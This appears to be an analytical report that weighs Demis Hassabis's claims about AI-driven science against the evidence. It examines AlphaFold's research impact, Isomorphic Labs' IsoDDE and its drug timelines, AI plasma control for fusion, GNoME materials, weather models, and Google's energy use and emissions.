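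More than two million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database, including over 600,000 in low- and middle-income countries, according to Google DeepMind's *Solving an extinction mystery*. This is good evidence that the benefit reached people far beyond the company. *Solving an extinction mystery* also claims that the database has saved up to a billion years of research. Five years of laboratory work for each of 200 million structures would give that total, but nobody would have done that work for most of these proteins, so the figure doesn't measure the time researchers saved.

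Andrea Pauli's laboratory used AlphaFold to study fertilisation in zebrafish. Her team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of the eggs, was essential to the process, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. The prediction led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and they confirmed this with experiments. The researchers chose the question and tested the answer, but they would have struggled to get the structural information without AlphaFold.

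Several researchers have tried to measure how much AlphaFold has changed biology as a whole, which a few success stories can't show. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, used citations to identify scientists whose work built on AlphaFold 2 and compared them with other researchers in structural biology. The scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher, but published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept full control of the methods and the report.

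Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to match scientists with similar earlier careers, but they accept that they can't establish cause and effect, because the scientists who adopted AlphaFold may have been more productive anyway. Hill and Stein give some reason to suspect this. They found that the total number of experimental structures researchers submitted barely changed after AlphaFold's release, and they cite the economist Zhengyi Yu's finding that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Yu's *The Impacts of AI at Scale* avoided the problem by comparing all structural biologists, whether or not they used AlphaFold, with life scientists in other fields. The structural biologists published no more papers than before, but their new projects received 10% more citations.

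Hill and Stein themselves compare proteins rather than scientists. Only about 8% of the roughly 547,000 proteins in their sample had an experimental structure before July 2021. AlphaFold's predictions added little for these proteins but were mostly new information for the rest. If AlphaFold mattered, research on the second group should have grown faster. For example, if papers about the already solved proteins rose by 10% and papers about the others rose by 32%, the relative increase would be 20%, because 1.32 divided by 1.10 is 1.2.

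Hill and Stein found a relative increase of 16% to 25% over the whole period after the release, depending on how they counted papers, and of 35% to 40% by 2024. The number of papers about each group of proteins had been growing at a similar rate beforehand, and by 2024 papers about the previously unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. This is the most convincing of the three studies, though it has not been peer reviewed. It shows that biologists turned towards proteins they had neglected, but some may have moved from the better-known proteins, so total research may have grown much less. Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug testing.

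### What AlphaFold still can't do

Biologists have good reasons to keep running experiments. Hill and Stein cite Terwilliger and colleagues, who compared about 100 predicted and experimental structures and estimated that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. Proteins also change shape, and a biologist may need to know a protein's shape when it is attached to a particular drug or in a more acidic environment. AlphaFold 2 usually gives only the default shape, but researchers can design an experiment for the conditions they care about.

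Some proteins have long stretches that never settle into one shape, so a single predicted structure can't describe them properly. AlphaFold 2 is also poor at predicting the effects of mutations. Changing one amino acid alters one letter in an alignment that may contain thousands of sequences, so the predicted structure may barely change even if the mutation stops the protein from working. Google DeepMind built a separate system to predict which mutations are harmful.

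Jumper and colleagues identified two further weaknesses in their own program. Its accuracy falls sharply when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences. It is also much less accurate for proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins in a larger complex.

AlphaFold's predictions now make experiments easier in many laboratories. To work out a protein's structure from an X-ray pattern, researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein, which was a problem if nobody had solved one. By early 2024, researchers had used AlphaFold predictions for more than half of the new X-ray structures that lacked a solved relative, according to Hill and Stein. That share counts only structures for which researchers had named a starting model.

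AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs presented in 2024, addresses some of these limits. It predicts how proteins fit together with other proteins, with DNA and RNA, and with ligands, the smaller molecules that bind to proteins. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis called AlphaFold 2's output a "static snapshot" and AlphaFold 3 the next step. He added that simulating a cell, with its cascades of interactions among many molecules, will require much better systems. AlphaFold 3 still predicts structures rather than movements, so it helps much more with complexes than with motion.

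Access to AlphaFold 3 was also more restricted. When the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2024, Google DeepMind provided a free website with usage limits but did not release the code. Many scientists protested in an open letter that they couldn't check the results or build on them properly. The company released the code that November, but only for non-commercial use, and academics had to apply for the trained model. Isomorphic Labs could use the system to look for drugs. Google DeepMind had commercial reasons for these restrictions, and the free website is still a benefit.

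### Why proteins suited AI

AlphaFold succeeded largely because proteins fit Hassabis's three criteria well: a huge search space, a clear objective, and plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Proteins easily met the first criterion, based on Levinthal's numbers.

AlphaFold 2 was trained to match the structures that laboratories had found, rather than to minimise free energy, as a folding protein tends to do. This was an even clearer target, but it existed only because people already knew the structures of a very large number of proteins.

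Those answers were the hardest thing to obtain. Jumper and colleagues report that around 100,000 unique proteins had known structures. As a rough estimate, the experiments would have cost $10 billion, at $100,000 per protein. The results were also in one public archive, the Protein Data Bank, partly because journals since the 1990s have required researchers to deposit their structures there before publishing. AlphaFold also built on earlier statistical methods, as Rothman (2023) points out in *Starting at Go*, an essay on the Lasker Award that Hassabis and Jumper received.

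Few areas of science have an archive like this. Without one, a company that wants another AlphaFold may first have to pay for the experiments or find a simulator accurate enough to replace them. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also mention the risk that scientists will concentrate on problems that suit AI and neglect the rest. Their results suggest that AlphaFold made structural biologists more adventurous within their field, but can't rule out such a shift across science more widely.

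### From AlphaFold to AGI

AlphaFold is very good evidence that AI can be a tool for science, but it has none of the generality that defines AGI. It can't read a paper, choose an experiment or predict the weather, and this doesn't seem to have made it less useful to biologists. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that society should build more narrow systems, pay for the data they need, and not build AGI. This would provide many of the benefits Hassabis promises without the problem of controlling a machine with the full range of human abilities.

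Hassabis's best reply starts with AlphaFold's origins. In his lecture, he calls the company's work on games "a critical stepping stone" and thanks the teams behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero, another game-playing program. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Kavukcuoglu are two of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 34 authors. When the company's Atari results came out, years before AlphaFold, Hassabis told a staff meeting that they would one day win a Nobel Prize with this technology, according to Mint. AlphaFold 2 also drew on language research. It uses a form of attention, the method at the centre of the Transformer, and was trained in part to fill in hidden amino acids in the alignment, much as a language model learns to fill in missing words.

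This history shows that a laboratory aiming at AGI can produce a narrow system of great value, and that general methods can move from one field to another. The mission probably also helped by attracting talented people and a great deal of money. But the history does not show that anyone needs to finish building AGI to get such systems. AlphaFold 2 didn't use reinforcement learning, the method most closely associated with DeepMind's pursuit of AGI. It learned from structures that people had already worked out, rather than improving by playing against itself as AlphaGo did. It did borrow from the Transformer, but the Google researchers who invented that were working on language, so a laboratory with no interest in AGI could have borrowed it too.

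Hassabis can also argue that a general model would make narrow systems more useful. It could read the literature, pick a promising protein, run AlphaFold and propose an experiment. A more capable model might find the next problem that meets the three criteria and build the system to solve it. Jumper's team supplied the general intelligence to do this for proteins, and a machine that could do their job might produce many more systems like AlphaFold.

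This is a good reason to expect AGI to add something to narrow systems, but AlphaFold can't show how much. Hill and Stein's results suggest that once protein structures became easy to obtain, progress towards drugs still depended on slower work, such as finding out what a protein does in a living animal.

The argument also makes it harder to call AGI a tool. With AlphaFold, a biologist chooses the protein and decides how to use the prediction. A general model that chose the protein and acted on the prediction would be an agent, and AlphaFold's record of staying under human direction would be very little evidence that the agent would do the same.

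## From protein structures to medicines

Hassabis has claimed much more for AI in medicine than AlphaFold has delivered so far. In April 2025 he told the American broadcaster CBS that AI could help cure most diseases within the next decade, according to Inc. Russia. He said that a new drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars to develop, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. By May 2026, according to *2030年AGI倒數計時？* on the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, he was talking about curing major diseases within our lifetime, a much looser deadline. Both accounts paraphrase him in other languages, so some of the difference may come from translation.

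His wording in English is just as ambitious. In a Davos interview that appeared in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he gave "solve all disease" and building AGI as examples of goals that people have to break into smaller steps. In October 2026 he told Mint that the way to change Americans' low opinion of AI was to actually cure cancer. Then, he said, "people could really start feeling the benefits of AI directly in their lives". He described the obstacles as "hard things, but not impossible things".

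The comparison between ten years and a few weeks is misleading, because the ten years include human trials, while "months or weeks" only makes sense as a claim about designing the molecule. In the Davos interview, Hassabis counted the ten years from understanding a disease target to having a drug ready for the market. No computer can shorten the trials to weeks, because doctors have to wait and see what happens to the patients. Hassabis knows this, and told a summit in Dublin in October that science outside mathematics still needs "real-world loops" of hypothesis and experiment, according to Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*.

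### Why a structure is only one step

Alphabet launched Isomorphic Labs in November 2021 to do that design work. Hassabis told Fortune that knowing a protein's structure is "only one small part" of discovering a drug.

Most medicines work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Researchers first have to choose a protein that matters to the disease, called the target. AlphaFold can often predict its shape. Chemists then need to find a pocket on its surface and design a molecule that fits the pocket, holds on tightly enough, and mostly leaves the body's other proteins alone. The molecule also has to reach the right tissue before the liver breaks it down, and it must not poison the patient.

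A molecule's *binding affinity* is how tightly it holds on to its target protein, which a picture of the protein doesn't show. Chemists usually express affinity as a dissociation constant, K, the concentration at which a drug occupies half of its target proteins. At a concentration C, the drug occupies a share C / (C + K) of them. If the concentration in the blood is 10 units, a drug with a K of 10 occupies half of its targets. A molecule that fits the same pocket but has a K of 1,000 would occupy only about 1%, and would probably be useless at that dose.

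### What IsoDDE predicts

In February 2026, Isomorphic described its Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE, in a 27-page technical report called *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. IsoDDE is a set of models that predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together, how strongly they bind, and how an antibody binds to its target. The models also predict which pockets in a protein a drug could use, starting from only the protein's amino acid sequence.

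Some pockets are hidden until a molecule opens them, so they are very hard to find from the protein's ordinary shape. Isomorphic Labs gives the example of NKG2D, a receptor on immune cells. IsoDDE correctly predicted how an inhibitor sits in a hidden pocket between two copies of the receptor, but AlphaFold 3 did not.

The most useful benchmark result comes from Runs N' Poses, a test outside researchers designed to find out whether models can handle proteins and molecules unlike those they trained on. On the least familiar cases, IsoDDE placed the small molecule accurately only about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller on familiar structures, but drug designers most need improvement on unfamiliar ones, since a new target is often unlike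 earlier targets.

For antibodies, Isomorphic counted how often each model predicted the contact surface very precisely across 334 test cases. IsoDDE did so 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, an open-source model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The lead over Boltz-2 is less impressive than it looks, because the two ratios imply that AlphaFold 3 also succeeded more than eight times as often as Boltz-2. The company also says IsoDDE predicts binding affinity better than the best physics-based methods, which simulate the forces between atoms and take far more computing time.

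IsoDDE fits this report's definition of a tool fairly well, because chemists choose the target and decide which molecules to make. It covers more tasks than AlphaFold but is still narrow, because it only works on molecular biology. That may change, as Isomorphic Labs (2026) said in November that it was combining these models with "proprietary agents" that reason about biological systems. Hassabis also expects future agents to be able to carry out a whole drug research programme, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026).

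### Nobody outside has checked the results

Isomorphic self-published the technical report and has not released IsoDDE. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated the benchmark results. Isomorphic ran and scored the tests itself, so they are much weaker evidence than AlphaFold 2's blind test at CASP.

Even so, specialists took the report seriously. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is building open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*. He was especially impressed by the results on unfamiliar molecules, which suggested to him that the company had done something new, though he added that "we know nothing of the details".

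The affinity results are the hardest to judge. A model can appear to predict well if its training data contained molecules chemically similar to the test molecules, since it can give a similar answer. Researchers call this data leakage and guard against it by carefully separating the training and test examples. The computational chemist Pat Walters, quoted by Patsnap Synapse, pointed out that Isomorphic doesn't describe how it made that separation, so "it's tough to gauge performance". The figures may still be right, and Isomorphic has little reason to fool itself about a system it uses every day. But an outsider can't tell how good IsoDDE is until its molecules do well in experiments that the company publishes.

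### No drug in trials yet

Isomorphic had about 17 drug programmes when Hassabis spoke at Davos in January 2026, and he planned to have hundreds eventually. The number was still 17 in October, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, which calls them candidate molecules. Its own programmes are mainly in cancer and immune disease, and Hassabis has also mentioned cardiovascular disease. Several programmes were in the final laboratory and animal studies required before a company can ask regulators to approve a human trial. The company has not named any of the molecules, and The Pharma Letter reported in 2026 that nobody had yet taken one.

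In 2025 Hassabis said AI-designed drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, as CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reports. He was more cautious with Fortune, saying that if the preclinical work succeeded, Isomorphic would hopefully "start going towards clinical trials" by then. On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic announced positive preclinical results but did not publish the data or give a date for the first trial.

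A one-year delay is ordinary in drug development and doesn't show that the technology has failed. But it is poor early support for a claim about compressing ten years into weeks, especially since the company took five years to get this far.

Despite the delay, Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and another $5 billion in November. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the last two were the largest investments in any biotechnology company that year. Eli Lilly and Novartis became partners in 2024, paying $45 million and $37.5 million upfront, and Johnson & Johnson joined in 2026. These companies know a lot about drugs, so their interest is some evidence that IsoDDE is useful. But the upfront payments are small by the industry's standards, and most of the promised money depends on results.

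### How much time faster discovery would save

Hassabis puts the average time from drug target to market at ten years and the success rate at about 10%. As an illustration, designing the molecule might take three of those years, laboratory and animal safety tests one, human trials five and approval one. The split varies a great deal between drugs.

If AI cuts the design stage from three years to one month, the whole process still takes seven years and one month, because the other stages take seven years. Saving 29% of the time would be very valuable to patients, but it would not reduce the process to months.

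Designing drugs faster also does not, by itself, make them less likely to fail in trials. At a 10% success rate, a company has to test ten candidates, on average, for each drug that reaches patients. If all 17 of Isomorphic's programmes entered trials and each had a 10% chance of success, the company could expect an average of 1.7 medicines. The chance of getting none would be 0.9^17, or about 17%, assuming the programmes succeed or fail independently.

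Isomorphic's good reply to this is that AI should find better molecules as well as find them faster. Max Jaderberg, its president, says the company's advances translate directly into "better molecular profiles". If better molecules doubled the success rate to 20%, that would matter more than saving three years at the start. The same 17 programmes would yield 3.4 medicines on average, and the chance of getting none would fall to about 2%. The company would need only five candidates in trials for each success, and far fewer patients would take part in tests of drugs that don't work.

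The evidence from other companies' AI-designed drugs supports about half of this reply. Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the early record in 2024 and found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. This was well above the historical average. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, about 40% had succeeded, close to the historical average, although very few molecules had got that far. One of the more encouraging results since then came from Insilico Medicine, which used AI both to choose a target and to design a drug, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 71-patient trial, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial was too small and short to establish that the drug works.

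One would expect this pattern if AI had become good at chemistry but not yet at understanding disease. Even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if its target doesn't drive the illness, and predicting how tightly the molecule binds won't reveal whether it does. Isomorphic seems to recognise the problem, since it plans to spend part of the new money on understanding the biology of disease. A more general system might help choose better targets, and although that is still a hope, it is probably the best medical argument for building AGI.

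Hassabis plans to win the public over with a cure, but people would probably have to live with AGI before they saw one. On the illustrative figures above, a cancer drug that entered trials at the start of 2027 would reach patients in about 2033. Regulators sometimes approve cancer drugs on early results, which could bring that forward by a few years, but Hassabis expects AGI by 2029 at the latest.

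A cure might not be much evidence of AGI's value anyway. In April 2026, describing the slower path to AGI he would have preferred, Hassabis said he would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that", according to Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA*. The remark was casual, but it suggests he thinks specialised systems could have found a cure.

### Who gains from a private successor to AlphaFold

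At Stanford, Hassabis said DeepMind gave AlphaFold's predictions away because the "fundamental science layer" should stay free so that it does the most good, and that the commercial opportunity lies downstream in drug discovery. Under this division, Isomorphic earns money from particular drugs, not from the protein predictions. Hassabis added that AlphaFold had itself relied on openly shared data.

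The principle is reasonable, but IsoDDE isn't purely commercial. Predicting how a molecule binds to a protein helps in designing drugs, and it is also basic biology that a university laboratory might want for its own research. Access had already narrowed with AlphaFold 3, and Isomorphic has no plans to reveal how IsoDDE works. The range of free tools has stopped growing at the point where it became most valuable for medicine. This is partly a matter of competition, since several of Isomorphic's competitors also keep their best models private.

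Isomorphic's drug-company partners and its shareholders, who include Alphabet and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund, stand to gain most directly. Patients will gain if the drugs work and they or their health systems can afford them. The company has not announced any programme for the neglected diseases Hassabis hopes to treat, and investors who have put in $7.7 billion will want to recover their money first.

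He also argues that commercial success lets Google keep offering things like AlphaFold for free. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* gives some support for this, reporting that the free release caused friction inside Google because it brought in little revenue. Google DeepMind has since dissolved the AlphaFold team and moved some of its members to Isomorphic, while Jumper has left for Anthropic. The database remains available. John Moult, the co-founder of CASP, doubts that the break-up will do much harm, because outside groups are now extending the work.

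Those groups' chances of catching up with IsoDDE depend partly on where its advantage comes from. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to pharmaceutical companies' private data, and that nobody outside knows how much this helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, thinks private data wasn't essential and that open models can match and then surpass IsoDDE. If he is right, academic researchers may get similar tools for free within a few years. If private data did matter, they would need data that drug companies have little reason to share.

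## Fusion, weather, materials and the promise of abundance

Hassabis makes a similar promise about energy, and expects much more to follow from it. He uses "radical abundance" to mean a future in which AI-driven science removes most limits on energy and materials. He told Perrigo that AI would first help scientists master fusion, or find much better batteries or superconductors, which carry electricity without losing any. Clean energy would then cost "basically zero". Countries could end water shortages by running desalination plants, and could make rocket fuel by splitting seawater into hydrogen and oxygen. Cheap fuel would make space easier to reach, and people could mine asteroids for whatever is scarce on Earth.

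He told Fortune in January 2026 that this could begin in 10 to 15 years if AI is "done right", and that people would then use the new energy sources to "travel the stars". But he had told Perrigo that the infrastructure for mining asteroids would take decades to build. The 10-to-15-year estimate makes more sense as a forecast of when the science will be ready.

The later steps don't follow easily from the first. Fusion fuel is cheap, but the price of electricity must also cover the cost of building the power station. A 400-megawatt plant that cost $4 billion, lasted 30 years and ran 90% of the time would generate about 95 terawatt-hours over its life, so construction would cost about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, before interest, repairs or wages. Energy is usually less than half the cost of desalinated water, and fuel is a small part of the cost of a rocket launch. Free electricity would make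 water cheaper, but a city would still need to buy the desalination plant and lay the pipes.

Defenders of the argument could reply that AGI would make construction cheap too, by designing simpler plants and running the robots that build them. This is probably the best reason to think abundance needs general intelligence. However, the projects Google DeepMind offers as first steps are mostly narrow systems. In the conversation he published with Manyika, Hassabis named fusion, weather and material design as problems that fit his three criteria for today's AI.

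### Shaping plasma in a Swiss tokamak

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. On Earth the fuel has to become a plasma, an electrically charged gas, at more than 100 million degrees Celsius. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to keep the plasma away from its walls. Physicists often want a tall, narrow plasma because it performs better. But a plasma of this shape tends to drift up or down until it hits the wall, so the magnets have to correct its position thousands of times a second.

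Engineers normally design several controllers to control the plasma in a tokamak, each responsible for something different, such as the plasma's position or its current. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced them with a single neural network on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network received 92 measurements of the magnetic field around the vessel and the currents in the coils, along with the plasma shape the physicists wanted. It set the voltage of each of TCV's 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

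The network learned by reinforcement learning, entirely in a simulator, and earned more reward the closer the simulated plasma came to the target. A second, larger network helped during training by estimating how much reward each choice would bring later. Only the smaller network had to run on the real machine, which helped because the controller had less than a ten-thousandth of a second to respond. The researchers also varied the physical properties they were unsure of, so that the controller wouldn't rely on the simulator being exactly right. They then ran the network on TCV without further training.

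The controller held the plasma in several shapes, including tall ones, and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at the same time for a fifth of a second. This showed that AI could control a plasma's shape. It didn't show that fusion power was close, because TCV is a research machine whose experiments last a few seconds at most, and it doesn't generate power. Other laboratories have since taken up the approach. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites similar work on the American tokamak DIII-D and on China's EAST and HL-3.

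The controller is an agent, since nobody could approve its thousands of actions one at a time. Physicists still direct it by setting the target, and the network can only change the voltages of some magnets for a few seconds. It is also as narrow as AlphaFold. An agent like this is easy to control mainly because it can do so little, which would not be true of AGI.

### What the work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems adds

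Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts, which it hopes will produce more fusion power than it takes to heat the plasma. Only one machine has done this so far, according to a post on the company's own blog, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026).

Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes three ways the laboratory is helping CFS. It has built TORAX, a free simulator that calculates how heat, electric current and matter move through the plasma, so that CFS can run millions of virtual experiments before it turns SPARC on. AI systems also search these simulations for the combination of magnet currents, fuel and heating that would produce the most power within the machine's limits. Finally, the researchers are extending the Swiss work from controlling the plasma's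 shape to managing its heat. SPARC's exhaust will concentrate intense heat on a small area of the wall, and a controller could move the hot spot back and forth to spread it.

One of the search methods, AlphaEvolve, uses Gemini models to write and improve computer programs, so a general model contributes something here. CFS says TORAX has already saved its staff countless hours. But nobody has yet tested any of this on a plasma in SPARC. Commercial Fusion's *DeepMind and CFS announce research partnership* points out that DeepMind's role is to improve modelling and operation, not to change the machine's core design. If SPARC succeeds, most of the credit will belong to the people who designed and built it, especially those behind its powerful new magnets.

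In October 2025, Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reported that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) would fully turn on SPARC in late 2026 or early 2027. By July 2026 the machine was about 80% complete, and CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, had no update on the completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. CFS has raised $4 billion in total. It plans to follow SPARC with ARC, a 400-megawatt power station in Virginia that it expects to supply the grid in the early 2030s (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). Trabish's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (2026) reports that experts disagree about how soon fusion could be commercial.

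Even a successful SPARC would be some way from a useful power station. If 25 megawatts of heating produced 50 megawatts of fusion power, that would count as net fusion energy. But a turbine that turned 40% of the heat into electricity would generate only 20 megawatts, less than the heaters used.

Alphabet has invested in CFS since 2021 and has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from ARC, half of the plant's planned output. Early customers help a new technology get built, and others may benefit later if the cost falls. At first, though, much of the benefit would go to Alphabet, which needs the power itself.

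### Crystals that may not be useful

Better batteries and superconductors would need new materials, and in 2023 Google DeepMind announced that it had found a very large number of candidates. Its system, GNoME, searches for stable crystals, meaning those that wouldn't release energy by breaking down into other compounds. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues described it in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*.

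GNoME starts with known crystals and generates new candidates, for example by swapping one element for another. A neural network estimates each candidate's energy. Researchers check the promising ones with a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics and add the results to the training data to improve the next round of estimates. This produced 2.2 million candidates that looked stable compared with crystals already known. About 381,000 of them still looked stable when also compared with one another. The previous total was about 48,000. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals.

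The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*. They found very little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds were minor variations on known ones, and more than 18,000 contained radioactive elements too scarce to be practical. They also objected to calling the compounds "materials", a word they thought should mean substances with some demonstrated use.

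These calculations can mislead. A robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, using predictions from GNoME and another database. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the compounds was new. One common problem was that the computer predicted two metals arranged in a regular pattern, but in a furnace their atoms often swap places at random, producing a disordered compound that chemists may already know.

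Despite the criticism, GNoME can still be useful, since a good list of stable crystals can save chemists from trying hopeless ones. But its predictions are much less useful than AlphaFold's. Biologists already know that the proteins they look up exist, and often why they matter, whereas chemists who look up one of GNoME's crystals don't know how to make it, what it would cost or whether it does anything interesting.

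As with AlphaFold, a more general system might help with the work that remains. In December 2025, Google DeepMind said it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain that would work with Gemini and have superconductors as a main focus. The plan at least addresses the right problem, since researchers have predicted far more materials than they have tested.

### Weather forecasts that people already use

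Weather forecasting is the most successful of these projects, though better forecasts won't make energy free. The intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces the leading conventional forecast. It divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses a supercomputer to solve the equations for how air, heat and moisture move.

Google DeepMind's GraphCast learns to forecast from past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, at about a million points around the globe, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then repeats the step using its own predictions as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and less than a minute on a single AI chip. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with the main forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 1,380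 combinations of variable, altitude and how far ahead the forecast looked. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them.

GraphCast gives only one forecast and was trained to be close on average. If a storm could go north or south, the safest guess is a blurred storm somewhere in between. GenCast, which Price and colleagues presented in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, avoids this by producing many forecasts. It starts each step with random noise and gradually refines it into a realistic weather pattern for 12 hours ahead, so different noise gives a different forecast. If 10 out of 50 forecasts send a storm over a city, the city has roughly a 20% chance of being hit. GenCast beat the European Centre's set of forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures, and took eight minutes to produce a 15-day forecast.

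In November 2025 Google released WeatherNext 2, which needs only one pass through the network for each step, runs eight times as fast as its predecessor and can forecast hour by hour. Google says it is more accurate than the previous WeatherNext on 99.9% of variables and lead times, but a comparison with its own earlier model is weaker evidence than the tests against the European Centre.

Hurricanes provided a more independent test. Google DeepMind began publishing experimental cyclone forecasts in June 2025, and the US National Hurricane Center used them during that year's Atlantic season. In a preliminary analysis, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami found that the model's five-day forecasts misplaced storms by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model. As Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October, about 40 of the model's 50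 forecasts correctly showed it reaching Category 5, the highest level. The season had only 13 named storms, so the model's lead may turn out smaller over several years, but this is still strong evidence from real forecasts.

Meteorologists use these systems as tools, and still compare the models and decide what warning to issue themselves. None of the systems needed general intelligence, but they did need decades of weather records, which the European Centre had assembled with the help of its physics-based model. They also still start from the Centre's estimate of current conditions. The Centre, which isn't trying to build AGI, has run its own AI forecast since February 2025.

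The benefit can spread quickly because a forecast is easy to copy. Google's flood forecasts now cover more than two billion people in around 150 countries, according to Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). But coverage only means that a forecast exists for the place where someone lives. People there still have to receive the warning, believe it and have somewhere safe to go.

### What better cooling saves

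Google DeepMind has also used AI to save energy directly. In 2016 it announced that a system trained on data from Google's data centres had reduced the energy used for cooling by 40%. Total overhead, which includes all electricity not used for computing, fell by 15%. At first the system recommended settings to the operators. By 2018 a newer version was changing the settings itself, within limits the operators had set. This shift from tool to narrow agent caused little difficulty, and the operators could take back control at any time.

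The saving is a small share of a data centre's total electricity use. Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, gives Google's overhead as 0.09 units of electricity for every unit used for computing. If that is the overhead after a 15% cut, it would otherwise have been about 0.106 units, so the system would save 0.016 units out of 1.106, or 1.4% of the total.

Google's data centres used 42 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). Achieving the 2016 result in all of them would save about 0.6 TWh a year. But their consumption rose by 11.8 TWh in 2025, according to New Project Media's *ORIGINATION* (2026), and growth at that rate would cancel out the saving in less than three weeks. Even if Google eliminated its overhead, it would save only about 8%. The method would do more good elsewhere, since the industry's average overhead is 0.54, and cutting that by 15% would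 save about 5% of total consumption.

### Google's electricity use and emissions

Google's total electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025, to roughly 3.5 times its 2019 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Joshi (2026) compiled the company's figures back to 2011 in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* and found that this was easily its largest increase. A plant of ARC's size running 90% of the time would generate about 3.2 TWh a year, so Google would need about 14 of them to meet its 2025 demand of 43.6 TWh, and nearly four to cover one year's growth in its data centres.

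Google's greenhouse gas emissions rose by 18%, the largest annual increase it has reported, to the equivalent of 14.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *구글 온실가스 배출량 역대 최대폭 증가···AI 집중 영향* (2026). Emissions from its own operations fell by 2%, but those from its supply chain grew by 25%, largely because manufacturers in Asia used electricity from fossil fuels to make more chips and servers for it.

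The 14.5 million tonnes leave out some supply-chain emissions that Google excludes from its climate targets. The fuller figures in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* add up to 18.8 million tonnes. Both totals give Google credit for the clean energy it buys. This credit lowers the emissions from its purchased energy to 2.8 million tonnes, from the 15.1 million it would report if it used the average emissions of the grids that supply it. The credit is partly fair, because Google's contracts help to pay for new wind and solar farms. However, its data centres also run when there is little wind or sun, and about 35% of their electricity in 2025 was not carbon-free.

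Google replies that it has become much more efficient. Brandt writes that better hardware and software, along with clean energy, avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, and that the company's footprint would otherwise have been five times as large. The comparison is with a Google that did just as much computing on worse equipment, but that company would have faced far higher electricity bills and might well have done less. Efficiency is worth having, but it also makes computing cheaper, which encourages people to use more of it.

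Brandt also replies that nine Google products helped people and organisations cut about 41 million tonnes of emissions elsewhere, roughly three times the company's own footprint on its narrower measure. Nest thermostats reduce home heating and cooling, for example, and Google Maps suggests routes that use less fuel. Ernst & Young's review did not cover the estimate, which could be twice too high, but even then the savings would be valuable. However, several of these products existed before Gemini, and a thermostat doesn't need a model that can write software, so the savings are a better argument for narrow AI than for the data centres now driving Google's demand.

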